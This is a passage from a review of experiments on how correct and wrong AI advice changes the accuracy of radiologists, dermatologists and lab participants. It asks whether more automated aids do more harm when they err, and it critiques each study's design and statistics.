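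| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the software missed | Median sensitivity (share of cancers detected) | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women with false alarms | Median specificity (share correctly cleared) | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader found about ten of the 14 cancers that the software missed when reading without AI, and between five and six with it. Dividing the loss by the unaided sensitivity suggests that the software's failure to flag these cancers turned roughly 45% of the correct answers into wrong ones.

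The readers did better on the false alarms with AI than without it. These women were hard to clear even without advice, since the typical reader wrongly suspected cancer in 11 of the 14. The scores may also have reassured readers who were already worried. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram with three AI marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did so when they could see the AI's marks. The software's output counts as a false alarm here because the threshold was 10, but it was partly right, since the scores were fairly low.

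Something other than the software could also explain both changes. Everyone read without AI first, and by the second reading they could have become less willing to suspect cancer for some other reason, which would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. A further session without AI would have tested this. The eye-tracking offers some evidence against this explanation, because *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' gaze changed only when the software was wrong.

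The changes in gaze were small, though. On the cancers that the software missed, readers fixed their eyes on the image 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. That reduction of about 6% seems too small to explain why detections of these cancers fell by almost half. As in the life-support experiments, some people may have looked at the evidence without taking it in.

An average over all cases can hide this kind of harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without a commercial AI product. With AI, the radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better overall and spent more time looking at real tumours, as RSNA reported. Average sensitivity and specificity did not differ detectably.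 Those averages would look the same if a gain on the cancers that the software marked had cancelled out a loss on the ones it missed.

### Evidence that radiologists use AI too little

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI output less weight than it deserved, which suggests that they don't generally trust AI too much. In the experiment, first reported in 2023, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the output of a real classifier, CheXpert, which gave the probability of various conditions. According to the 2023 draft, the radiologists saw no marked regions.

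The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The classifier alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its output, the average gap between their estimates and the classifier's fell by 18.3%, but they became no more accurate on average.

This average combines gains and losses. The output helped when the classifier was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when the classifier gave an intermediate probability. It also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and harmed those who would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong.

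Agarwal and colleagues explained this pattern with a model of how people combine evidence. In a simplified form:

log odds after seeing the AI = log odds before + b × (weight of the AI's evidence)

The odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A radiologist with b = 1 gives the AI's evidence its full weight. The researchers call giving it too much weight (b above 1) automation bias and giving it too little (b below 1) automation neglect. The model that best fitted the data had b below 1.

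But the radiologists made a second mistake, which can lead them to give the AI's output too much weight. They treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI that responds to the same shadow gives her little new evidence, so she should change her mind less than if it had found something she hadn't seen.

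A radiologist can neglect AI advice and still be misled by it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 3 to 2. The classifier's output is low, and taken alone it should divide the odds by 9. She gives it half its weight on the logarithmic scale (b = 0.5), so she divides by 3, which makes her odds 1 to 2, or a chance of 33%. But she had already noticed most of what made the output low, and the new evidence justifies dividing only by 1.5, which would leave a chance of 50%. She has therefore moved too far, even though she discounted the advice. If the patient does have pneumonia, the AI has led her from correctly thinking it likely to wrongly thinking it unlikely.

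The finding that radiologists underweight AI advice therefore doesn't contradict the mammography experiments, but it is evidence against the claim that radiologists generally defer to AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes dismiss its correct findings.

The chest X-ray experiment also doesn't measure how much performance falls when the advice is wrong. The researchers planted no errors, and a probability of 50% is neither correct nor wrong advice. A better comparison would separately analyze the cases where the classifier gave a high probability to a healthy patient or a low one to a sick patient.

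Doctors in training can also be slow to change their assessments when given AI advice. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents assess 223 breasts without AI and, four weeks later, reassess them with a commercial AI product. The residents changed their BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of readings. With AI, they identified 82.3% of the breasts that experts had placed in category 4 or above, up from 72.0% without it.

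This looks very different from the behaviour of the inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment, but the residents could see their own earlier answers when they reassessed each breast. The 9.7% also includes readings where the software agreed with them, so it is much lower than the rate at which they switched when it disagreed.

### How much experience protects radiologists

Experience seems to help radiologists reject advice they can see is wrong. In the 2023 mammography experiment, the most experienced group had the smallest fall in performance, and false alarms about aneurysms had no detectable effect on very experienced neuroradiologists. This is plausible because someone who has seen thousands of vessel loops can recognise one that software has mistakenly marked as an aneurysm.

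Experience may protect radiologists less when the software marks nothing. The British screening readers were highly experienced, yet they missed far more cancers when the software failed to mark them. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, noted the same contrast in an editorial that Hall described. She warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software might not notice if it performs worse after an update. But the British study had no inexperienced group, so we don't know whether beginners would have done worse.

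Agarwal and colleagues report that a 2024 reanalysis of the chest X-ray data by Yu and colleagues found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided performance predicted how AI affected them. But the reanalysis looked at AI's overall effect, so experience could still matter when the advice is wrong. Less experienced radiologists may gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice, so that the overall effect on them is similar to the effect on other radiologists.

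### Why comparing these studies does not test automation

It is tempting to treat the two mammography experiments as a test of the human-factors claim. A suggested BI-RADS category does more of the work than a mark with a score, so the claim predicts that wrong categories do more harm. The very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by 36.8 points with wrong categories, while the British readers' sensitivity dropped by 32 points when marks were missing. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it means very little:

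| | Categories (Dratsch and colleagues) | Marks with scores (Taib and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Simulated | Commercial product |
| Readers | 5 very experienced radiologists | 10 screening readers, most of them experienced |
| Wrong output | Incorrect category | No mark on a cancer, or a mark on a healthy breast |
| Correct answer | Exact BI-RADS category | Whether there is cancer |
| Comparison | Correct advice on other mammograms | Same mammograms without AI |
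| Result | 36.8 points worse | 32 points worse on missed cancers, 18 points better on false alarms |

The two main figures measure different things. The 36.8 points include whatever the radiologists gained from correct suggestions, while the 32 points are a loss from the unaided baseline. If the very experienced radiologists would have been right on 70% of the mammograms without help, wrong categories would have lowered their accuracy by 24.5 points, and the marks would look more harmful than the categories.

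The answer also depends on which kind of error we count. Marks look about as harmful as categories when we count missed cancers, but helpful when we count false alarms. Someone could therefore choose the comparison that fits what they expected, citing false alarms if they thought more automation would do more harm and missed cancers if they didn't.

Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw only probabilities and gave them too little weight, while those in the 2023 mammography experiment saw a recommended category and had falls in performance of up to 59.9 points. This is what we would expect if wrong advice did more harm once an aid moved from analysing to choosing, but the experiments also differed in other ways that could have affected how much the radiologists relied on the AI. Those who saw probabilities had studied figures on the classifier's accuracy and 50 examples of its output,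 and they used real predictions to look for different diseases.

The 2023 mammography experiment could have compared two levels of automation by adding just one group of radiologists, who would have read the same mammograms with the same heatmap but no suggested category. Their aid would have been less automated under any of the rules for ranking aids, and it would have been wrong on the same images.

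## Medical image studies that compare several forms of advice

To test whether wrong advice does more harm at higher automation, a study needs at least two forms of advice that can be clearly ranked by degree of automation, the same errors in each form, and separate results for correct and wrong advice. Several teams have compared forms of advice on medical images, but most wanted to know which form helps most or which explanation works best, so their designs only partly meet these conditions.

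### Skin lesions, with faulty advice in one form

Tschandl and Rinner and their colleagues published one of the largest comparisons in 2020. They trained a neural network to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign, and presented its output in three forms:

- Class probabilities: a percentage for each of the seven diagnoses.
- Malignancy score: a single percentage, the chance that the lesion is malignant.
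- Similar images: the pictures in a database that most resemble the lesion, with their known diagnoses.

The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. They diagnosed each lesion alone, saw one form of support, and then answered again. Class probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but the other two forms did not improve it.

The class probabilities are more automated than the malignancy score, because adding up the three malignant percentages gives the score. They also put one diagnosis at the top, which in effect suggests an answer. The reader still has to make the diagnosis from the similar images, so these rank below the class probabilities under the 2014 rules. But the images also contain evidence that the percentages lack, so the stage-by-stage test can't rank the two.

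In early 2020, the researchers tested faulty advice in a separate experiment with 155 participants, using only the class probabilities. On two of the images each person saw, they switched the percentages so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. The median participant gained 9.5 points with the unaltered output and lost 6.3 points with the faulty output. People at every level of experience, including experts, were vulnerable. But nobody saw a faulty malignancy score or a faulty set of similar images, so the experiment can't show whether the harm depends on the form of the advice.

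The switched percentages were probably also more misleading than the network's own mistakes. In the first experiment, people who disagreed with the network's top diagnosis usually kept their own answer only if the network had ranked it second or third. When a classifier makes a mistake, it often ranks the right diagnosis just below the wrong one. Switching the percentages at random tends to move the right diagnosis much further down the list, which gives readers who chose it little reason to keep it.

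The first experiment's data would allow a fairer test. The network was wrong on about 22% of the images in a balanced set like the ones that participants saw, and those errors affected all three forms. The participants made 13,428 diagnoses, spread about evenly over the three forms and a fourth that showed other people's votes, so the network's top diagnosis was wrong in roughly 750 diagnoses per form. The article doesn't split each form's results by whether the network's top diagnosis was right, but someone with the data could. They would have to exclude the lesions on which the network had picked the wrong kind of cancer, because the malignancy score could still be right on those.

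Even then, the seven-way task would make the result harder to interpret. A malignancy score of 84% doesn't indicate which of the three cancers a patient has, so people can't adopt it as an answer. If wrong scores did little harm, one reason might be that even correct scores had little influence on the diagnosis. The comparison would be fairer if participants had to decide whether to do a biopsy, since both forms of advice are directly relevant to that decision.

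People who saw the score also had to choose their own threshold. On average, they switched between benign and malignant diagnoses at a score of about 17%.

### A heatmap followed by a decision

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. They saw two forms of output from a real classifier, which gave the right answer on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The study appeared in 2025, but its data are from 2021.

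Each participant read three examinations, judging each image first without and then with the classifier's heatmap. After the last image in each examination, they saw the classifier's decision, "pathology" or "no pathology", and its confidence as a percentage. A heatmap with a decision is more automated than a heatmap alone under any of the ranking rules, and both forms of advice came from the same classifier with the same errors.

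The results make it possible to separate the two steps:

| Group | AI output | Accuracy without AI | After heatmap | After decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Everyone | Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Students | Correct | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | Correct | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
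| Qualified radiographers | Wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the classifier was right, the whole 13.4-point gain came after participants saw its decision. When it was wrong, 3.5 points of the 4.8-point loss came after they saw the heatmap, and the other 1.3 came after the decision. Among students, the heatmap accounted for 5.7 points of the 9.6-point loss. The more automated step appears to have brought nearly all of the benefit and little of the harm, which would contradict the claim that benefit and harm grow together as automation increases.

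But the decision always came second, and other things changed at the same time. Participants gave their first two answers for single images and their last for the whole examination. A fracture may be visible from one angle and hidden from another, so judging all the images together should be more accurate even without AI. Participants had also just seen all the images a second time.

The researchers collected answers that would have solved this problem but left them out of the analysis. After the last heatmap, and before learning the classifier's decision, participants looked at all the images again and said whether they saw an abnormality. With these answers, the researchers could have compared judgements on the same examination immediately before and after participants learned the decision.

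Suppose the second look raised accuracy by 5 points on all examinations. The decision would then have added 8.4 points when it was right and taken away 6.3 when it was wrong, which looks much more like a trade-off. If the second look helped equally on both kinds of examination, we can remove its effect by subtracting the change in accuracy when the output was wrong from the change when it was correct. By that measure, the heatmap increased the advantage of correct over wrong output by 3.5 points, and the decision increased it by another 14.7. The decision therefore seems to have influenced people more than the heatmap did, but we can't tell from the data how much of that influence was harmful.

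The figures for wrong output are also imprecise, because they come from 92 final answers and the published counts don't agree. The students and the qualified radiographers together gave 48 correct answers, but the row for everyone lists 52. The difference is about four percentage points, which is more than the whole change after the decision. The participants' unaided accuracy was close to 50% on a yes-or-no question, perhaps because many read the X-rays on their phones. People who are so unsure of their own answers may follow advice more readily than someone at a hospital workstation.

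### A box around the finding

Bernstein and colleagues (2023) varied simulated AI advice on chest X-rays in two ways, only one of which changed the degree of automation. The basic aid displayed "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers told radiologists in one session that the hospital would keep the AI result in its records, and in another that it would not. The aid did the same work in both sessions, so the difference is whether anyone could later find out that a radiologist had overruled it.

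In the last session, the result again stayed in the records, and the aid also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it displayed "abnormal". The box adds help with gathering information without removing any other help, so this aid is more automated. All the sessions had the same 12 wrong results.

| Session | Cancers missed when AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
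|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the aid was wrong, the radiologists did better with the more automated version. They missed fewer of the cancers that it had labeled normal (p = .04). They also raised fewer false alarms, but that difference was not significant (p = .19). When the aid correctly labeled an image abnormal, they found more cancers with the box. If these results are right, adding the box improved performance with both correct and wrong advice.

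The improvement on missed cancers is odd, because the aid drew no box on those X-rays, so the display was the same as in the session without boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images, which left them more attention for the ones marked "normal". This would be a benefit of automation, contrary to the usual assumption that people look less closely when they have a more capable aid.

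The order of the sessions may be a simpler explanation. The session with the box always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same 90 X-rays three times and had used two AI programs that made mistakes. They may have become more sceptical or more practised. They are unlikely to have remembered many individual images, because the sessions were nearly four months apart on average. The drop from 33.0% to 20.7% also represents only two or three readings.

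The radiologists also raised more false alarms when they believed that the hospital would keep the AI result on file (p = .03), perhaps because disagreeing with a recorded result feels legally risky. Researchers who compare two aids should therefore tell both groups the same thing about records. They should also give both groups the same description of the AI's reliability. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* varied this description for people classifying images of fictional tissue samples.

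### Explanations added to a suggested category

The mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) compared three forms of advice, which are easy to rank because each includes everything in the one before it. One group of radiologists could see a suggested BI-RADS category. A second group could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a chart of how features such as the shape and density of a mass had contributed to the suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand. The same wrong suggestions appeared in all three forms.

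Radiologists gave the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. This 50-point fall is about as large as those in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But both percentages cover everyone in the study, including four further groups who had all the explanations and had heard different things about AI beforehand. The researchers found no significant difference in diagnostic errors between the three forms of advice. They don't report accuracy with each form separately for correct and wrong suggestions, so gains from correct suggestions could have cancelled out losses from wrong ones.

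The experiment was also too small to reliably detect anything but a very large difference between two forms of advice. Its 92 radiologists were in seven groups of about 13. As in the earlier example with 14 people per group, the difference on the wrong suggestions would have to be nearly 30 points.

The third form hardly differed from the second in practice. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. A more automated aid can't have much effect if people don't use what makes it more automated. They opened the heatmap before the suggestion in about half of all cases, so many had probably begun to form a view of the image before they saw the proposed category.

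Other comparisons of explanations have the same gap. According to *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, but a heatmap together with the algorithm's certainty raised it by 2.8 points. The level of certainty also had the most influence on whether they changed a diagnosis. That influence is useful when more certain advice is more likely to be right, but the classifier in the radiography study was 99.3% confident in one of its wrong diagnoses.

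In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, the type of AI output did not significantly affect radiologists' assessments of lung nodules on CT scans. The radiologists changed their advice on follow-up in only 12 of 140 assessments, so any difference between types could only have been small.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists used simulated AI to judge how far lung cancers had spread. They said they would be more willing to adopt the AI if it came with any of three types of explanation. The study measured their opinions of the AI and not the accuracy of their staging.

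### Feedback in place of a recommendation

*Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) deliberately varied automation, which the studies so far had varied only as a by-product. It tested whether doctors and medical students make better decisions when an aid gives no recommendation. Eleven doctors and ten students used two simulated systems to diagnose forearm fractures in children and choose treatments.

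The more automated system recommended one diagnosis and one treatment, and explained both. The less automated system gave feedback on each diagnosis or treatment the user proposed, so the user could compare several. The researchers placed the first system at level 4 of automation in choosing an action and the second at level 3. Everyone used both systems, in random order. In every third case in each block, the system miscalculated how far the broken bone had shifted and therefore favoured an unsuitable treatment.

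The 2014 rules rank the single recommendation as more automated than the system that gives feedback on the user's own ideas. The stage-by-stage test doesn't, because only the second system gives that feedback. The timing also differs, since the feedback comes only after the user has thought of a treatment.

For each person, the researchers subtracted the accuracy score with the less automated system from the score with the more automated one. They then compared these differences between doctors and students:

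| Difference in accuracy score | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.39 (SD 0.68) | 0.25 (SD 0.89) |
| Cases with wrong advice | −0.27 (SD 1.10) | 0.70 (SD 2.21) |

On these figures, both groups did better overall with the recommendation than with the feedback. When the advice was wrong, students did better with the recommendation, but doctors did slightly better with the feedback. Only the doctors' result fits the human-factors claim. De Vries and colleagues suggest that students may lack the knowledge to use a system that leaves the choice to them. This is plausible, because someone who can't think of the right treatment can't ask for feedback on it.

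The evidence for this is very thin. The difference between doctors and students on wrong advice was not significant (p = .211), and the researchers acknowledge that the study was underpowered. They did not test whether the two systems differed when the advice was wrong, but a rough calculation from their averages puts that difference one standard error from zero for students and even closer to zero for doctors. Even the direction is uncertain, because positive values favour the less automated system according to a note under the published results, but the researchers interpret them in the discussion as favouring the more automated one.

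### A clear interaction without a difference in automation

A better-designed experiment in 2022 tested 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, on chest X-rays. Each physician diagnosed eight patients with the help of simulated advice, which was correct for six patients and wrong for two. The experimenters chose at random which patients came with wrong advice, so the same X-rays appeared with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. The advice was a diagnosis already filled in on the screen, which the physician could accept, edit or discard.

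The study compared two forms of advice. One included a box around the area that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The other included a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, for the physician to compare with the patient's.

| | Box on the patient's X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
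| Fall (calculated) | 69.2 points | 59.2 points |

The interaction was significant (p = .01 after correction for multiple tests). Of the 10-point difference between the falls, 7.5 points come from higher accuracy with correct advice, which was a clear gain. The other 2.5 points come from lower accuracy with wrong advice, a loss that could easily be due to chance (p = .39). However, each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment was less able to detect a loss than a gain.

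The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the box made errors more dangerous. It also doesn't test automation, because both forms supplied the same finished diagnosis. The box helped the physician find the relevant area and the typical X-ray helped her compare it with a known case, but there is no rule for deciding which kind of help is more automated. The physicians also spent less time on the advice when it came with a box, perhaps because they checked it less or because the box was quicker to check.

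Experiments outside medicine have since found similar patterns. In Mishra and colleagues' 2026 study of used-car prices, people followed the AI more when they could see that its assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, even though the AI was right just as often when the assessments disagreed.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covers three studies of different kinds of AI support. In one task, people given explanations from a language model often agreed with correct predictions but recovered least from wrong ones, while people given predicted probabilities recovered most. This order fits the human-factors claim if an explanation takes over more of the reasoning than a probability does, but the differences were not significant.

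### Which studies meet the requirements

The table covers the six medical experiments above that examined wrong advice. Only Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with the box and the radiography study satisfy all three conditions for a test. In both, the more automated form of advice always came last, so its effect could be due to the order.

| Study | AI | Forms ranked by automation | Same errors in every form | Results split by form and by correct or wrong advice | Main obstacle |
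|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and Rinner, 2020 | Real, with some outputs altered | Class probabilities above malignancy score | No, planted errors in class probabilities only | No | Faulty advice in one form |
| Chest X-rays with a box or a typical image, 2022 | Simulated | No | Yes | Yes | Neither form is more automated |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated | Yes, for the box | Yes | Yes | Box always last, five radiologists |
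| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated | Yes | Yes | No | About 13 radiologists per group |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 2025 | Real | Yes | Yes | Yes | Decision always second |
| de Vries and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated | By the 2014 rules only | Yes | Partly | 21 participants |

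## Laboratory studies that compare several forms of advice

A few experiments have given people machine advice in several forms, with errors in each, on tasks such as looking for an object in a room or solving a puzzle. Almost anyone can do these tasks, whereas medical experiments often have few participants because reading X-rays takes years of training. The tasks also have undisputed right answers.

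### An arrow, a map or a picture

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 psychology students to find objects made of toy building blocks. The students sat facing 48 of these objects and wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer images to the wearer's view of the room. Before each search they had five seconds to study a picture of the target. They then searched either unaided or with one of three cues:

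- Arrow: it pointed towards an object and became a circle around it when the student looked there.
- Minimap: a plan of the room from above, with a box around one object.
- Icon: the picture of the target, which stayed in view during the search.

The cues were simulated, and for half the students they were always right. For the other 28, each type of cue was wrong in two of its 12 searches (17%). In those searches the target was not in the room, and the arrow or minimap indicated a similar-looking object. The correct response was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present". The researchers had warned these students that the cues might be unreliable.

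Without a cue, students were right about 65% of the time.

| Cue | Accuracy when correct | Accuracy when wrong | Fall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 76 points |
| Icon | 80% | 43% | 37 points |

Performance fell 39 points more with the arrow than with the icon when the cues were wrong instead of correct. Performance with the arrow was 9 points better than with the icon when cues were correct and 30 points worse when they were wrong. The difference on the wrong-cue searches was significant (p < .001). Warden and colleagues call this an example of the lumberjack effect.

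But the icon never gave wrong advice. When the target was missing, the icon still showed the right picture, and students could compare it directly with the similar object in the room. Students with the arrow had to compare that object with a picture they remembered. The arrow ranks higher under the 2014 rules because it proposes a particular object, while the icon leaves that choice to the student. The stage-by-stage test can't rank the two, since only the icon keeps the picture in view. The result may therefore reflect how easily students could check what they had found.

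The arrow and the minimap are a fairer comparison, because both picked out one object and made the same kind of error. The arrow is slightly more automated, as the student doesn't have to translate a map into a view of the room. When the cues were right, students were faster and more accurate with the arrow. When the cues were wrong, performance was almost identical, so the arrow's extra help did no visible extra harm. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the researchers did not test the difference statistically, and accuracy was already near 13%, which left little room for one cue to do worse than the other.

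An older experiment suggests the opposite. According to Warden and colleagues, Yeh and Wickens (2001) gave soldiers a cue that was right 85% of the time, either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset. The arrow helped more than the hand-held cue when it was right, and did more harm when it pointed at something that wasn't a target. However, the soldiers had to look down at the hand-held display, whereas the students in Warden's experiment saw both the arrow and the minimap in the headset.

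The arrow was the better aid in the 2023 experiment, even though wrong cues caused a larger fall in performance with the arrow than with the icon. With two wrong cues in 12, overall accuracy comes to about 76% with the arrow and 74% with the icon. The icon also made students slower than they were with no cue. Assuming students kept reacting in the same way, the icon would have led to more correct answers than the arrow only if the cues had been wrong on more than about 23% of searches.

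### Blind following and self-reliance

Students whose cues were sometimes wrong scored about 13 points lower overall than those whose cues were always right. Warden and colleagues considered two explanations. Students might have followed the cue even when it was wrong. Or, knowing it could be wrong, they might have trusted it less and relied more on their own judgement, which was less accurate than the cue. This would lower their accuracy even when the cue was right.

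To separate poor judgement from blind following, the researchers looked only at the searches with a wrong cue. A student who ignores the cue should err about as often as a student without one, which they put at roughly 30% of the time (although an accuracy of 65% implies 35%). With the icon, students erred on about 60% of these searches, so about half of the errors could come from poor judgement. With the arrow and the minimap, the researchers put the error rate at about 92%. Poor judgement can't explain a rate that high, so they attributed most of these errors to blind following.

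The simple model of following rates supports the researchers' conclusion and separates followed advice from students' own mistakes more exactly. Under its assumptions, students followed the wrong arrow on about 80% of searches and made their own mistakes on another 7%. With the icon, the figures are 34% and 23%, if choosing the similar object counts as following.

The students with perfect cues were right on 92% of searches with the arrow, compared with 89% for the other group when its arrow was correct. That gap would have been much wider if self-reliance had been the main problem. It accounts for only about 2.5 points of the 16-point difference in overall accuracy with the arrow between the two groups, and the rest comes from the searches with a wrong arrow.

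Students took longer when the cue was wrong, even with the arrow, so "blind" may be too strong a word. Some probably hesitated and then followed the arrow anyway. Part of the delay may also come from the few who rejected it and had to search the rest of the room.

The unaided baseline of 65% may be too high for searches in which the target was missing. Warden and colleagues do not give unaided accuracy separately for these searches, and a student searching without help might also settle on the similar object. If so, the estimates of blind following are too high.

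### The same search with a real classifier

In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, a person or a script plays the part of the machine. *Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (2024) replaced the script with a trained neural network, YOLOv5, which recognised the objects in live pictures from a camera on the headset. Raikwar (2024) gives the details in *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience*. Of the 53 participants, 25 had an arrow controlled by the classifier, which was right 88.9% of the time, and 28 had an arrow that was always right. Everyone searched for the same 40 objects with the arrow and without it.

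| Group with the classifier | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow correct | 88.3% | 7.3 s |
| Arrow wrong | 33.1% | 16.3 s |
| No arrow | 89.6% | 9.7 s |

These figures give a fall of 55 points, but they conflict with others in the same study. Overall accuracy with the classifier's arrow was 90.7%, and an overall figure can't be higher than both of the figures it combines. Raikwar also reports that participants followed 88 of the 112 wrong cues, so they were right on at most 21% of them. If that count and the overall figure are correct, accuracy with a correct arrow was above 99% and the fall was about 78 points.

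Whichever figures are right, a real model's mistakes misled people on a large scale. The classifier's arrow saved a little time but did not significantly improve accuracy. The following-rate model predicts this lack of improvement when an aid is about as accurate as its users.

Raikwar concludes that the bias was worse than in the simulated version, but accuracy with a wrong arrow was higher here, at 33% compared with 13%. This task was also easier, because participants could study the picture for as long as they liked, the target was always in the room, and the classifier could correct itself once the camera had the target in view. The study used only the arrow, so it could not test whether a more automated cue causes a larger fall in performance.

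*Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025) varied the number of cues and how much they revealed about location. Two cues together worked better than one, particularly for targets outside the wearer's immediate view, and performance declined when cues were wrong. The abstract doesn't report that decline separately for each type of cue, so it doesn't show whether wrong cues cause a larger decline at higher automation.

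### An aid that removes options

An aid can also take over part of a choice by ruling out options. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. They watched 40-second videos, each ending in an emergency such as a low battery or strong wind, and then had seven seconds to choose an action from a list of six. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

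Each step is more automated than the one before. People with only one available action decided faster and more accurately than the other groups. This is to be expected, because the remaining action was always the right one and they only had to click it in time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions in pairwise tests.

The AI never removed the right action in the nine emergencies that counted towards the score. In a tenth emergency, no action could save the drone in any group, and the researchers left it out of the accuracy figures. The study therefore could not test whether wrong advice causes a larger fall in performance at higher automation.

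Removing the right option would have stopped people from choosing it even if they knew it was right, whereas people can reject a wrong recommendation. Accuracy would drop to zero in every restricted group because of the screen's design, even if nobody trusted the AI too much. When the screen offers only one option, a person working with the AI can't be more accurate than the AI alone. A fair test would grey out the actions the AI rejected but still let people select them, perhaps with an extra click.

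People restricted to one option also felt less autonomous than the other groups, and the gap grew over the session. They found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did. Faas and colleagues mention a case study of loan officers whose job was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to get the decisions they wanted. People who can't overrule an aid may look for other ways around it, which would be hard to detect in a short experiment.

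### Explanations and probabilities on two kinds of puzzle

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison and used real models throughout. In one experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles that show a grid of shapes with one missing and offer eight possible answers. In another, 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), with four possible answers each. Each group had 20 students, and each student worked on ten problems. The researchers chose problems so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

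Everyone with AI help saw the AI's predicted answer. Some groups also saw an explanation from a language model or the AI's probability for each possible answer. One LSAT group saw explanations written by human experts. The researchers measured recovery, the share of wrong predictions for which the student rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one. This is the same as accuracy when the advice was wrong.

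| Task | Support | Accuracy, prediction correct | Recovery, prediction wrong | Fall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Prediction and model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 68.0 points |
| Visual | Prediction and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 38.3 points |
| LSAT | Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 35.0 points |
| LSAT | Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 20.0 points |
| LSAT | Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 32.1 points |
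| LSAT | Prediction and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 41.7 points |

On the visual puzzles, performance fell much more with the explanation than with the probabilities, but the differences in recovery across the four AI groups were just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The groups also saw different puzzles. The predictions shown with explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while those shown with probabilities came from a smaller network built for such puzzles.

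Students without AI solved 24.6% of the visual puzzles, compared with the 37.5% recovery with probabilities. A wrong prediction is unlikely to have made people better at the task. The probabilities may have helped by showing the right answer as a close second, or the puzzles that the smaller network got wrong may have been easier for people.

The LSAT experiment is a better test. All the predictions came from one model, GPT-5, and one group saw the model's explanation as well as its prediction, so that group's support was more automated under any of the ranking rules. The fall in accuracy was 6.7 points larger with the explanation, as expected if the claim is true, but wrong advice did no extra harm. Students who saw the explanation were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, by 27 points when the prediction was right and by 20 points when it was wrong.

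The evidence that explanations helped students recover is weaker than the reported test result implies. The paper gives the same result for recovery as for overall accuracy (H = 22.30, p < .001), which suggests a copying error. A rough test on the recovery rates, treating all answers as independent, gives a statistic of about 7 and a p-value of about .07. The gain in overall accuracy is much clearer. The study also had no unaided LSAT group, so it cannot show whether students given wrong predictions did worse than they would have done alone.

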